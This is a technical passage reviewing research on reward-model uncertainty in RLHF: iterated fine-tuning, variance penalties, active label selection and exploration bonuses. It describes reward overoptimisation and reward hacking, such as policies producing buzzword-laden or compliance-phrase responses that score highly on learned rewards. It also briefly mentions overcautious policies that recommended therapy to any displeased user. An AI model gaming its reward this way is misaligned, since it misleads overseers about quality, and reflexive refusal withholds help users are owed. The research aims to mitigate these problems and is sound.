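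Optimisation tends to move towards responses whose rewards are poorly known, because their scores are the most likely to be far too high. For example, suppose a reward model scores 16 responses that have the same true reward, and its errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for eight responses and 1 for the other eight. About 99% of the time, one of the eight poorly known responses gets the top score, which is then about 1.4 points too high on average.

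An exact posterior mean would not have this bias on average, because the prior pulls uncertain reward estimates towards typical values. But most developers fit reward models without a carefully chosen prior, and no prior removes the errors caused by a wrong preference model.

### Fresh labels on the new policy's responses

The usual remedy is iterated fine-tuning, with fresh labels on the new policy's responses. This practice is commonly traced to Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which called it iterated online RLHF. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also lists an earlier example from 2020, by Stiennon and colleagues.

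Bai and colleagues noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first model and scored its responses with both. The two models agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second. Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to a lack of comparisons between high-scoring responses.

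To solve this, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the existing ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. They repeated this roughly every week. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they deployed several versions of the policy at once.

The final reward model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly in the original data, 70% in data from policies that picked the best of several samples, and 67% in data from the iterated policies. Accuracy can fall like this without the reward model getting worse, because better responses are harder to tell apart, as Bai and colleagues point out, and even a perfect reward model can't predict the noise in the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a perfect reward model's accuracy would be 74% if the two rewards in every pair were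 1.05 points apart and 67% if they were 0.71 points apart.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that fresh responses help. Bai and colleagues trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the original data, and another using about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, although the total number of comparisons was about the same. The mixed data were also more varied, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from high-scoring responses.

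New labels help only if the question put to labellers bears on what is uncertain. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. These policies had harmlessness scores at the top of the range in the comparison data. To produce that data, crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful of two responses, so the labels showed what to avoid but gave little information about what a thoughtful refusal looks like. Asking the same question in further rounds would not have filled that gap. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the behaviour by training on more helpfulness prompts, and they planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response instead of the more harmful one.

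### Four rounds against a gold reward

Wolf and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) could track the reward model's error from round to round because a gold model supplied their labels.

The policy was a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of the four rounds, the policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty, and Wolf and colleagues tested it on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran one configuration with four random seeds and the rest with eight. They compared different ways of carrying over the data, the reward models and the policy.

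| Carried between rounds | Options | Outcome by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest 1,000, all of them, or a fixed-size sample from every round | Keeping all of them gave the highest gold reward |
| Reward models | The latest, the mean score, the lowest score, or a model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the mean and lowest scores came close to the result of keeping all comparisons |
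| Starting point of the policy | The original policy, the latest policy, or weights partway between the previous round's start and end | Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable |

When each round restarted from the original policy and trained the reward model on all comparisons, the gap between learned and gold rewards narrowed with each round, and the gold reward achievable at a given KL divergence rose. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, policies from the first round had negative gold rewards, while those from the fourth stayed positive. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

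Keeping all the comparisons means the fourth reward model trains on four times as many as the first. Wolf and colleagues credit the larger dataset for this option's advantage. But a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse at high divergence, which suggests that the source of the responses matters too. Fully separating the two effects would require a run with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses.

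Starting each round from the latest policy worked badly. If a policy had overoptimised in one round, training it with a better reward model in the next round did not correct this, and from the third round on, the average gold reward never rose above zero. Each round penalised divergence only from that round's starting point, so the policy's distance from the original accumulated across rounds. Starting from interpolated weights led to steady improvement but did not recover the most overoptimised runs.

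Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of learned and gold scores, after rescaling both to mean 0 and variance 1. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In every round, the discrepancy grew again once the policy had moved far from its starting point. This measure can detect differences that don't show up in average scores, but a low value does not mean that two rewards agree. For example, if scores are symmetric around their mean, a reward and its exact opposite have the same distribution after rescaling.

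Wolf and colleagues measured error against a gold reward, not the width of a posterior. Their ensembles combine reward models from different rounds, so disagreement between members would partly reflect differences in training data. The study therefore shows that iterated fine-tuning can make a reward model more accurate on the policy's own responses, but it does not show that a posterior would have narrowed as accuracy improved.

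They also ask whether the process must eventually settle. A reward model is stable if retraining it on responses from a policy optimised against it gives the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO does not generally meet this condition. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with Wolf and colleagues' penalty weight of 0.0001, changing one response's reward by 0.001 points would change its odds against another by a factor of 22,000, although real training stops long before that optimum. A stable reward model can also be wrong, because if it badly underrates some kind of response, the policy never writes that kind and so no label corrects the mistake.

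### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

A developer can penalise responses whose reward is uncertain instead of waiting for new labels. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one formula.

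They imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior $p$ over a response's reward with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays a price for moving away from $p$. The cautious reward is the lowest value that the adversary can reach:

$$
\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.
$$

The best choice for the adversary is $Q^*(r)\propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\tau}$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Taking logarithms gives $\log(Q^*/p)=-r/\tau-\log\mathbb E_p[e^{-r/\tau}]$. When one substitutes this into the expression above, the terms in $r$ cancel, leaving

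$$
\tilde r=-\tau\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].
$$

If the posterior is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average inside the logarithm is $\exp(-\mu/\tau+\sigma^2/2\tau^2)$, so

$$
\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}.
$$

A very large $\tau$ prevents the adversary from moving the reward away from its mean. A very small $\tau$ gives the lowest reward the posterior allows, which for an ensemble is the lowest score from any member.

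Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give a response 5 points and two give it 0. The mean is 4 and the sample variance is 4.4.

| $\tau$ | Exact cautious reward | Mean minus $\sigma^2/2\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −18.2 |

The Gaussian formula works well for large $\tau$, but for small $\tau$ it gives a value below every member's score, as Hahami and colleagues warn. They still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to determine the shape of the distribution.

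In the formula, $\tau$ sets the strength of both the variance penalty and the KL penalty on the policy. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for both only for simplicity, and they note that the two need not be equal. In practice, suitable values for the two can be very different. If $\tau$ were 0.0001, the KL penalty weight in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the variance would have a coefficient of 5,000, and a response whose reward has a standard deviation of just 0.1 would lose 50 points.

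The adversary also sets each response's reward separately, although one set of weights determines them all. In the two-weight example, a policy might write a response at $(1,1)$ half the time and one at $(1,-1)$ the other half. Each response's reward has a variance of 1.01, but the policy's average reward has a variance of only 0.01, because errors in the second weight cancel. The formula still penalises both responses in full.

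Bayesian averaging alone does not justify a variance penalty. The KL-penalised objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior replaces $r$ with $\mu$, and the variance disappears. Subtracting the variance therefore lowers the expected reward under the posterior. That can be sensible if bad outcomes matter more than good ones or if the posterior itself is doubtful.

Some penalised uncertainty may be irrelevant to the policy. Comparisons cannot determine how the reward depends on the prompt alone, and this ambiguity may add, say, 9 to the reward variance of every response to a prompt. A variance penalty then lowers the rewards of all these responses equally, which does not affect the choice between them. But a penalty on the standard deviation is distorted. For two responses with variances of 0.02 and 1.01, adding 9 to each shrinks the difference between their standard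 deviations from 0.86 to 0.16, so the penalty barely distinguishes between them. Measuring uncertainty relative to a reference response to the same prompt avoids this distortion.

Finally, no penalty can correct for a posterior that is too narrow. In the earlier mean-field example, the difference between the weights for facts and length had a variance of 0.02 instead of 2, so with $\tau=1$ the penalty for relying on that difference would be 0.01 points instead of 1.

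### Tests of uncertainty penalties

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of a penalty based on a posterior. The posterior was a Laplace approximation over the adapter weights of a reward model with 70 million parameters. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. The paper illustrates over-optimisation with a policy trained for too long. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, the policy produced a long string of phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. This response had a learned reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9.

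In their main test, Yang and colleagues sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and picked the best of $n$ by penalised reward. Without a penalty, the gold reward eventually fell as $n$ grew. Penalising either the variance or the standard deviation reduced this decline, and the variance penalty perhaps worked slightly better. An ensemble did much better than a single unpenalised model, and combining the ensemble with the Laplace penalty did better still.

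The test covers only a limited shift in the responses. Picking the best of $n$ responses changes the policy by at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$ nats, or 8.4 nats for $n=12{,}500$. Wolf and colleagues' policies moved by more than 200 nats. Yang and colleagues conclude that the benefit also holds for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

Their formula for combining an ensemble with Laplace variances also understates the uncertainty. It assumes the members are independent, so with five members the variance of the mean reward is a fifth of the average member's variance. But the members all train on the same comparisons, so fitting five of them adds no labels. The formula also leaves out the disagreement between the members' fitted rewards.

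Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty by the reward variance, so a policy is penalised more for making a response likelier when the reward for that response is more uncertain. In their main ensemble test, ten reward models with 2 billion parameters scored the responses of a GPT-2 policy, and a larger reward model served as the true reward. They trained 80 policies with an ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the variance-aware one.

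| Result over 80 policies | Ordinary penalty | Variance-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of the true reward between policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Share of policies worse than the reference policy | 29% | 5% |

The difference in average reward was not statistically significant, so the benefit came almost entirely from more consistent results. In six further tests with other policies and reward sources, the share of policies that did worse than the reference fell by 5 to 29 percentage points, again without a significant change in average reward.

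The six further tests are more artificial. A language model gave each response a range of scores, the training reward was a random draw from that range, and the true reward was its midpoint. The method therefore had the exact variance of the errors, and the errors were independent between responses. In a real reward model, errors can be shared between responses and hard to estimate.

The baseline may also have been too weak. Banerjee and colleagues describe an ordinary penalty with a weight of 1 and a variance-aware penalty whose weight is the variance. In the six artificial tests, the variance exceeds 1 whenever the range of scores is wider than 3.5 points, on a scale that usually ran to 100, so the variance-aware policies probably faced a much stronger penalty. Comparing them with policies given an ordinary penalty of the same average strength would show how much the variance itself contributes.

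The theory behind the method contains a mistake. Banerjee and colleagues state that the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta\sigma^2)$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. If one response has a reward of 1 and a variance of 0.02, and another has a reward of 0 and a variance of 1.01, the formula gives more weight to the first. Subtracting 2 from both rewards should make no difference, but the formula then gives more weight to the second, which is both worse and more uncertain. The derivation omits a prompt-dependent constant that must also be divided by the variance. The training algorithm does not use this formula, so the mistake does not invalidate the experiments.

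Uncertain scores can do extra damage in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good response scored 8, but a wordy one full of buzzwords scored 20 and raised the mean to 9. The wordy response had an advantage of 1.66 and the good one −0.15, so training would have made the good response less likely.

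Pan and colleagues train a reward model to predict quantiles of the reward, use these to form an interval for each response, and give responses with wide intervals less weight in GRPO. They report less reward hacking on three preference datasets. They set the width of the intervals by checking how often these contain the observed rewards in a held-out dataset. They prove that the intervals will then contain new rewards at the intended rate if the new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. But policy optimisation changes that distribution, so the guarantee is weakest for the responses where reliable intervals matter most.

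Other work penalises reward uncertainty in different settings. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) selects the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward from $n$ candidates, and proves a bound on how far that choice can fall short of the best one. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines ensemble disagreement with disagreement among annotators and reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents. Singha's tests used simple decision problems and simulated robots, not language models.

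Staying close to a reference policy is another form of caution, but Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that it can backfire. They used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy at three levels of conservatism, then optimised each version against an ensemble of three reward models while measuring its accuracy on school mathematics problems. As conservatism increased, their measure of cumulative reward hacking rose from 31 to 43 to 146, and the ensemble's average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09.

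This is weak evidence. With three conditions, a perfect ordering in a given direction occurs by chance one time in six, so the reported significance level below 0.05 cannot be right. Sahoo and colleagues also strengthened the second-stage penalty whenever they made the first stage more conservative, so either change could have caused the difference. They attribute the result to conservative policies losing variety, but the three policies had nearly the same entropy before the second stage. They also never subtracted the ensemble's variance from the reward, so the result has little bearing on uncertainty penalties.

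None of these studies reports that a laboratory tracks reward uncertainty while training a production model. Bai and colleagues came closest by comparing two reward models trained on separate halves of the data, but this was a research experiment, and two models give only a crude estimate of uncertainty.

### Caution and the next round of labels

A penalty protects the policy in the current round but can prevent the next round from resolving the uncertainty. Suppose the estimated weights in the two-weight example are 1 and 0.5. The familiar response at $(1,\,0.1)$ then has an estimated reward of 1.05, and the unfamiliar one at $(1,1)$ has 1.5. With $\tau=1$, subtracting half the variance gives 1.04 and 0.995, so the familiar response scores slightly higher. This caution is reasonable because there is a 31% chance that the unfamiliar response is actually worse.

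If new labels cut the second variance to 0.01 and left the estimate at 0.5, the penalised reward of the unfamiliar response would rise to 1.49 and the policy would move towards it. But a cautious policy may never generate the data needed to reduce the variance. With $\tau=0.1$, the penalised rewards are 0.95 for the familiar response and −3.55 for the unfamiliar one, and the policy practically never writes the unfamiliar response. If a policy's responses differ by only 0.1 in the second feature, each comparison contains a hundredth of the information about the second weight that it would with a difference of 1, and the same reduction in variance takes about 40,000 comparisons instead of 400.

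Removing the penalty does not always produce informative comparisons either. With $\tau=0.1$ and no penalty, the optimal policy produces the unfamiliar response 90 times as often as the familiar one, if the reference policy produces both equally often. About 98% of the pairs sampled from this policy would then contain two unfamiliar responses, which provide no information about how they differ from the familiar one. Pairing the new policy's responses with those of an earlier policy would allow that comparison. Wolf and colleagues drew both responses in a pair from the current policy, while Bai and colleagues had several versions deployed at once.

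A developer can also use separate rules for training the policy and for collecting data. Hahami and colleagues show that the variance enters the reward with the opposite sign if one treats $e^{r/\tau}$ as the probability that a response is optimal and averages it over a Gaussian posterior, which gives $\mu+\sigma^2/2\tau$. This reward favours the uncertain responses that the cautious version avoids, so it would be risky for a policy that users rely on but could help find responses worth labelling. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) likewise uses the variance from a Laplace approximation to choose which comparisons people should label.

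## Choosing comparisons that reduce uncertainty

Labelling 100,000 pairs at five minutes per comparison takes one person more than four years of full-time work, according to Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). Many of those labels add little information beyond what earlier ones provided. Active learning uses the current reward model to decide which pairs people should label next, and a reward posterior provides a criterion for choosing them.

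### Expected information gain

The standard criterion is the mutual information between a pair's label and the reward parameters, which is the epistemic part of the label's entropy. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, estimate it from $K$ posterior samples or ensemble members:

$$
I(z;\theta\mid\mathcal D)\approx H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K H(p_k),
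$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the first response wins according to sample $k$, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of a label with that probability. The gain is large when each sample makes a confident prediction but the samples contradict one another.

Take the facts-and-length posterior after its 40 comparisons, and two pairs with the same fitted reward difference.

| | 2 facts in 200 words against 1 fact in 100 words | 5 facts in 100 words against 1 fact in 300 words |
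|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward difference | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.35 | 8.5 |
| Probability that the first wins, averaged over the posterior | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Total uncertainty about the label | 0.86 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Average uncertainty once the weights are fixed | 0.84 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Information gain | 0.02 bits | 0.78 bits |

Nearly all the uncertainty about the left-hand label is aleatoric, while most of the uncertainty about the right-hand label is epistemic, so the right-hand label is worth about 45 times as much. A simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. It would also choose the right-hand pair here, but only by a small margin, and it would rank both pairs below a pair of equally good responses, whose label is worth nothing.

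Many systems use the variance of $p_k$ across samples instead. When the posterior is narrow, the information gain in nats is roughly this variance divided by $2p(1-p)$, so the two criteria usually give similar rankings. By contrast, Thompson sampling draws one reward function from the posterior and selects the response that this function scores highest, so it uses labels only on responses that might be good.

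### The determinant as a criterion

With a Gaussian posterior, one can also choose the comparison that most reduces the log-determinant of the covariance. Adding a comparison to the Laplace update lowers it by

$$
\log\det\Sigma-\log\det\Sigma_{\mathrm{new}}=\log\big(1+p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta r)\big),
$$

if $p$ stays at its current value. Half of this is the fall in the posterior's entropy. For the left-hand pair in the table it gives 0.02 bits, in agreement with the exact calculation. For the right-hand pair it gives 1.98 bits, although a label with two possible values cannot carry more than one bit. The approximation fails where the posterior is wide, which is where the most useful comparisons are. Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models.

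The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this kind of selection as better founded than heuristic rules. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the last linear layer of a reward model. They argue that good comparisons have very different features but only moderately different rewards. Both matter in the formula because doubling every feature difference in a pair multiplies $\mathrm{Var}(\Delta r)$ by four, but if the reward difference also doubles, from three points to six, $p(1-p)$ falls by a factor of 18. Shen and colleagues report better results than with other selection methods on several language models and datasets, and a further gain from comparing responses to different prompts.

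A determinant criterion gives equal weight to every direction in feature space, including directions no policy would exploit. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) question whether this criterion, or a related one that minimises the largest remaining variance, suits preference data. They propose two alternatives that needed fewer labels in their tests on real and synthetic preferences.

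The choice of annotator also affects how much a comparison reduces uncertainty. Liu and colleagues describe models in which annotator $j$ has a rationality parameter $\beta_j$ that multiplies the reward difference. The curvature from one label is then $\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)$, so on a nearly even pair, an annotator with $\beta_j=2$ provides about four times as much information as one with $\beta_j=1$.

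### The elliptical potential bound

For linear rewards, a standard result from the theory of sequential decisions limits how much uncertainty a series of queries can encounter. Let $\Delta\phi_t$ be the feature difference in query $t$, scaled to a length of at most 1, and let

$$
V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\Delta\phi_s\Delta\phi_s^\top,\qquad \lambda\ge1 .
$$

This is the precision matrix without the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$. The elliptical potential bound is

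$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta\phi_t^\top V_{t-1}^{-1}\Delta\phi_t\;\le\;2\log\frac{\det V_T}{\det\lambda I}\;\le\;2d\,\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{d\lambda}\Big).
$$

Each term on the left is the variance of a pair's reward difference just before its label arrives, and $T$ is the number of queries. The middle expression is twice the total fall in the log-determinant of the covariance. The first inequality holds because a query with variance $u$ multiplies $\det V$ by $1+u$, and $u\le2\log(1+u)$ when $u$ is between 0 and 1. The right side depends only on the number of features $d$, the prior precision $\lambda$ and $T$. It is the value reached when the queries cover all directions evenly, which makes $\det V$ as large as possible.

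With two features, $\lambda=1$ and 400 queries, the variances of the queried pairs sum to at most 21.2, an average of 0.053 per query. More data never increase a pair's variance under $V_t^{-1}$, so if each query is the available pair with the largest variance, no available pair can have a variance above this average after 400 queries.

The guarantee does not cover pairs outside the pool. Suppose every query has the feature difference $(0.71,\,0.71)$, so facts and length always rise together. The variances add up to 6.6, well within the bound, but the variance in the direction $(0.71,\,-0.71)$ stays at its initial value of 1.

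The bound is also loose when there are many features. With 20,000 queries, the bound on the average term is 0.19 for 512 features and 0.73 for 4,096, although no single term can exceed 1 anyway. Finally, it limits variances, not errors. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that if the linear model is correct, the error in a reward difference is, with high probability, at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\Delta\phi^\top V_t^{-1}\Delta\phi}$. That multiple is proportional to $1/[\sigma(S)(1-\sigma(S))]$, where $S$ is the largest reward difference the model allows. This factor is 22 for $S=3$ and over 400 for $S=6$.

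### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest test of uncertainty-guided selection is Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). It fine-tuned a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model supplied the labels in place of people. This model was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and had been trained on real human feedback. It converted its scores for the two responses into a Bradley-Terry probability and used that probability to sample a label. The labels therefore had aleatoric uncertainty, unlike those of Gao and colleagues.

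Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures.

| Procedure | Responses that receive a label | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two samples from the initial policy | Fit the reward model to all the labels, then train the policy |
| Periodic | Two samples from the latest policy, which changes every 25,600 labels | Each time, retrain both models from their starting points, using all labels so far |
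| Online | A random two of 16 samples from the current policy | Adjust both models after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The two of 16 samples on which an ensemble disagrees most | As for online, and also adjust the ensemble |

The ensemble has 100 small networks on top of the reward model's main network. Each adds a trainable part to a fixed, randomly initialised part, which preserves disagreement between the networks where there are no data. For each prompt, the procedure computes every pair's preference probability under all 100 networks and sends the pair whose probability has the largest variance to the simulator. A separate output, fitted in the usual way, provides the reward for training the policy. As in Bou and colleagues' experiment, the policy never trains on the uncertainty itself, but here the uncertainty determines which data are collected.

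The measure of success was the win rate, the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained policy's response to the initial policy's on 1,000 unseen prompts. Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels reached the same win rate as offline training with 200,000.

Much of this saving may come from differences between the two procedures that are unrelated to uncertainty, including whether the responses are fresh, how often the models change, and which pairs the policy trains on. The online procedures also include what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. The policy update weights a response by its predicted probability of winning minus one half, and the nudge adds a small positive constant to this weight. Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed unless they lowered the learning rate or went back to an earlier policy.

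Comparing periodic with offline training shows the effect of fresh responses most clearly, because both use the same update rules. Comparing information-directed with online training shows the effect of modelling uncertainty, because the two procedures are otherwise nearly the same. Information-directed exploration had the highest win rates, so selection helped. But Asghari and colleagues show this difference only as a gap between curves, and express only the comparison with offline training as a saving in labels. The tenfold saving over offline training is therefore an upper limit on what the posterior contributed.

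They also project a 1,000-fold saving, with one million labels matching a billion offline. This is an extrapolation from fitting the curve

$$
w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac na\Big)^{-b}
$$

to the win rates of each procedure, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants. A billion labels is 5,000 times more than any run used. For the saving to grow from about 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exponent $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training over the whole range. If the exponents became equal, the saving would stop growing. The formula also assumes that every procedure approaches a win rate of 100% with enough labels, which a reward model with a persistent bias would not do.

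Asghari and colleagues did not measure whether uncertainty fell. They report no ensemble variance over time, no posterior volume, and no error or calibration of the reward model on held-out pairs. The simulator that supplied the labels also judged the result, so the win rate measures progress towards the simulator's preferences, including any quirks. A higher win rate suggests that the learned reward improved where it mattered for the policy, but it doesn't show how many other reward functions remained plausible.

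The pairs selected in Asghari and colleagues' examples may reflect dissimilarity between responses rather than uncertainty about reward. When the policy was asked to classify the sentiment of a remark about water intake, its lowest-variance pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and its highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral". These choices are sensible, but they come from the ensemble before any training, when disagreement can only reflect how differently the pretrained network represents the responses. A rule that picks the two most dissimilar responses, with no reward posterior, might choose many of the same pairs, but Asghari and colleagues did not include such a rule.

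### Selection with a Laplace approximation

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin reduce the compute needed for the posterior by applying the Laplace approximation to a reward model's last layer, which has about 512 weights. Thompson sampling picks the first response, and a weighted score determines the second. When the weight $\alpha$ is 1, the second response is drawn with a probability that increases with its predicted score, and when $\alpha=0$, it is the response for which the predicted outcome has the largest posterior variance.

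They tested this on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, with another reward model in place of human labellers, and measured the reward model's accuracy.

| Selection | 1,400 labels (mean of three runs) | 3,500 labels (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Largest variance ($\alpha=0$) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mixture ($\alpha=0.5$) | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Strong rival ($\alpha=1$) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

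Every version did better than random selection, but the evidence that variance was responsible is weak. With 1,400 labels, the three versions in the table are nearly tied. With 3,500, the best version did not use variance to choose the rival response, although the posterior still influenced the choice of the first. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the reward model is more certain. The result could also be due to chance, since the larger experiment had one run per setting, and random selection did slightly worse there than in the smaller experiment despite having 2.5 times as many labels. They did not train policies to compare the resulting rewards or report how much the posterior contracted.

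### Exploration bonuses

Selecting comparisons from a pool works only if the policy has written informative responses. An exploration bonus changes the training objective to encourage unfamiliar responses, whereas the uncertainty penalties in the previous section discourage them. Computing a posterior for a large model takes a lot of computation, so several methods use optimism instead. They fit the reward model to the labels while favouring reward functions under which the best policy would earn a high reward.

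Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that the original form of this idea does nothing under the usual KL penalty. In this form, the bonus is the highest value that any policy can reach for the penalised objective:

$$
B(r)=\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}=\tau\log Z(x).
$$

Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

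$$
r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x).
$$

Comparisons constrain only the first term, and the bonus depends only on the second. Adding a constant to the reward of every response can therefore yield the whole bonus without changing the fit to the labels or the policy.

With some other penalties, the bonus works against exploration. If forward KL divergence replaces the usual penalty, the bonus amounts to the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The bonus is 0 for a policy that matches the reference and −0.37 for one that gives both responses equal probability, so it discourages the policy from trying the rare response.

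Earlier methods still improved results because their practical versions departed from the theory. One way to repair the bonus is to require the average reward over a fixed set of familiar responses to be zero. The reward model then can't raise $Z(x)$ by adding a constant to every reward, and raising $Z(x)$ means lowering the policy's probability of those responses.

Li and colleagues build this effect into their bonuses, one of which is the average of $-\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses from the reference policy. In the example, this bonus is higher for the even policy (−0.50) than for the policy that copies the reference (−0.82), so it favours the rare response. After three rounds of iterated fine-tuning with the usual KL penalty, a Mistral model's win rate was 78.4% without a bonus and between 79.7% and 81.0% with one. For a Llama model, it was 73.1% without a bonus and between 74.3% and 75.0%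 with one.

The benefit was larger where good answers were rare. Li and colleagues collected 12,000 mathematics problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts. Models trained on these problems with a bonus solved an average of 62% to 63% of test problems at least once in 16 attempts across three benchmarks, compared with 57% without a bonus.

These bonuses equate uncertainty with low probability under the reference policy. The two often go together, but there is little doubt about the quality of a string of random characters, even though it is extremely rare. The quality of a common response can also be uncertain if labellers have never compared it with its main alternative.

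Zhang and colleagues address this by taking the bonus from the comparisons collected so far. They average a frozen language model's hidden states over each response, project them to 512 features, and compute

$$
b_t=\gamma_t\sqrt{\Delta\phi^\top V_t^{-1}\Delta\phi},
$$

where $\gamma_t$ sets the overall scale. The bonus is large for pairs that differ in directions the earlier comparisons rarely covered. Updating $V_t^{-1}$ takes only a small calculation per comparison, and no posterior mean is required.

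Their theory is meant to show that varied data reduce the regret from exploration. In the worst case, the exploration part of the bound on total regret grows as $d\sqrt T$. If the average of $\Delta\phi\Delta\phi^\top$ is at least $\gamma$ in every direction in every round, they replace this with $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ plus a term that does not grow with $T$. But feature differences have length at most 1, so the averages over all $d$ directions add up to at most 1, and $\gamma$ cannot exceed $1/d$. The new rate is therefore at least $d\sqrt T$, which is no improvement except possibly in logarithmic factors. The condition also assumes that the policy keeps querying every direction, and the main danger is that it will stop querying some of them.

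The practical version raises a different doubt. It adds

$$
\alpha\,\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+b_t\Big)
$$

to the training objective for each past comparison, where $y'$ is one of its two responses and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Zhang and colleagues scale $b_t$ so that its typical value is 0.02. A shift of 0.02 changes the slope of the logistic function by at most 2%, so a typical bonus barely alters the push towards $y'$. If the policy already gives $y'$ at least its reference probability, a larger bonus even weakens the push slightly.

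The reported gains over the closest earlier method are small on general instructions, with win rates of 74.1% compared with 73.2% on one test and 92.8% compared with 92.4% on another. They are larger for programming, where the share of easy problems solved rose from 58.2% to 62.5%. A run with the same objective and $b_t=0$ would show whether the uncertainty term caused any of these gains.

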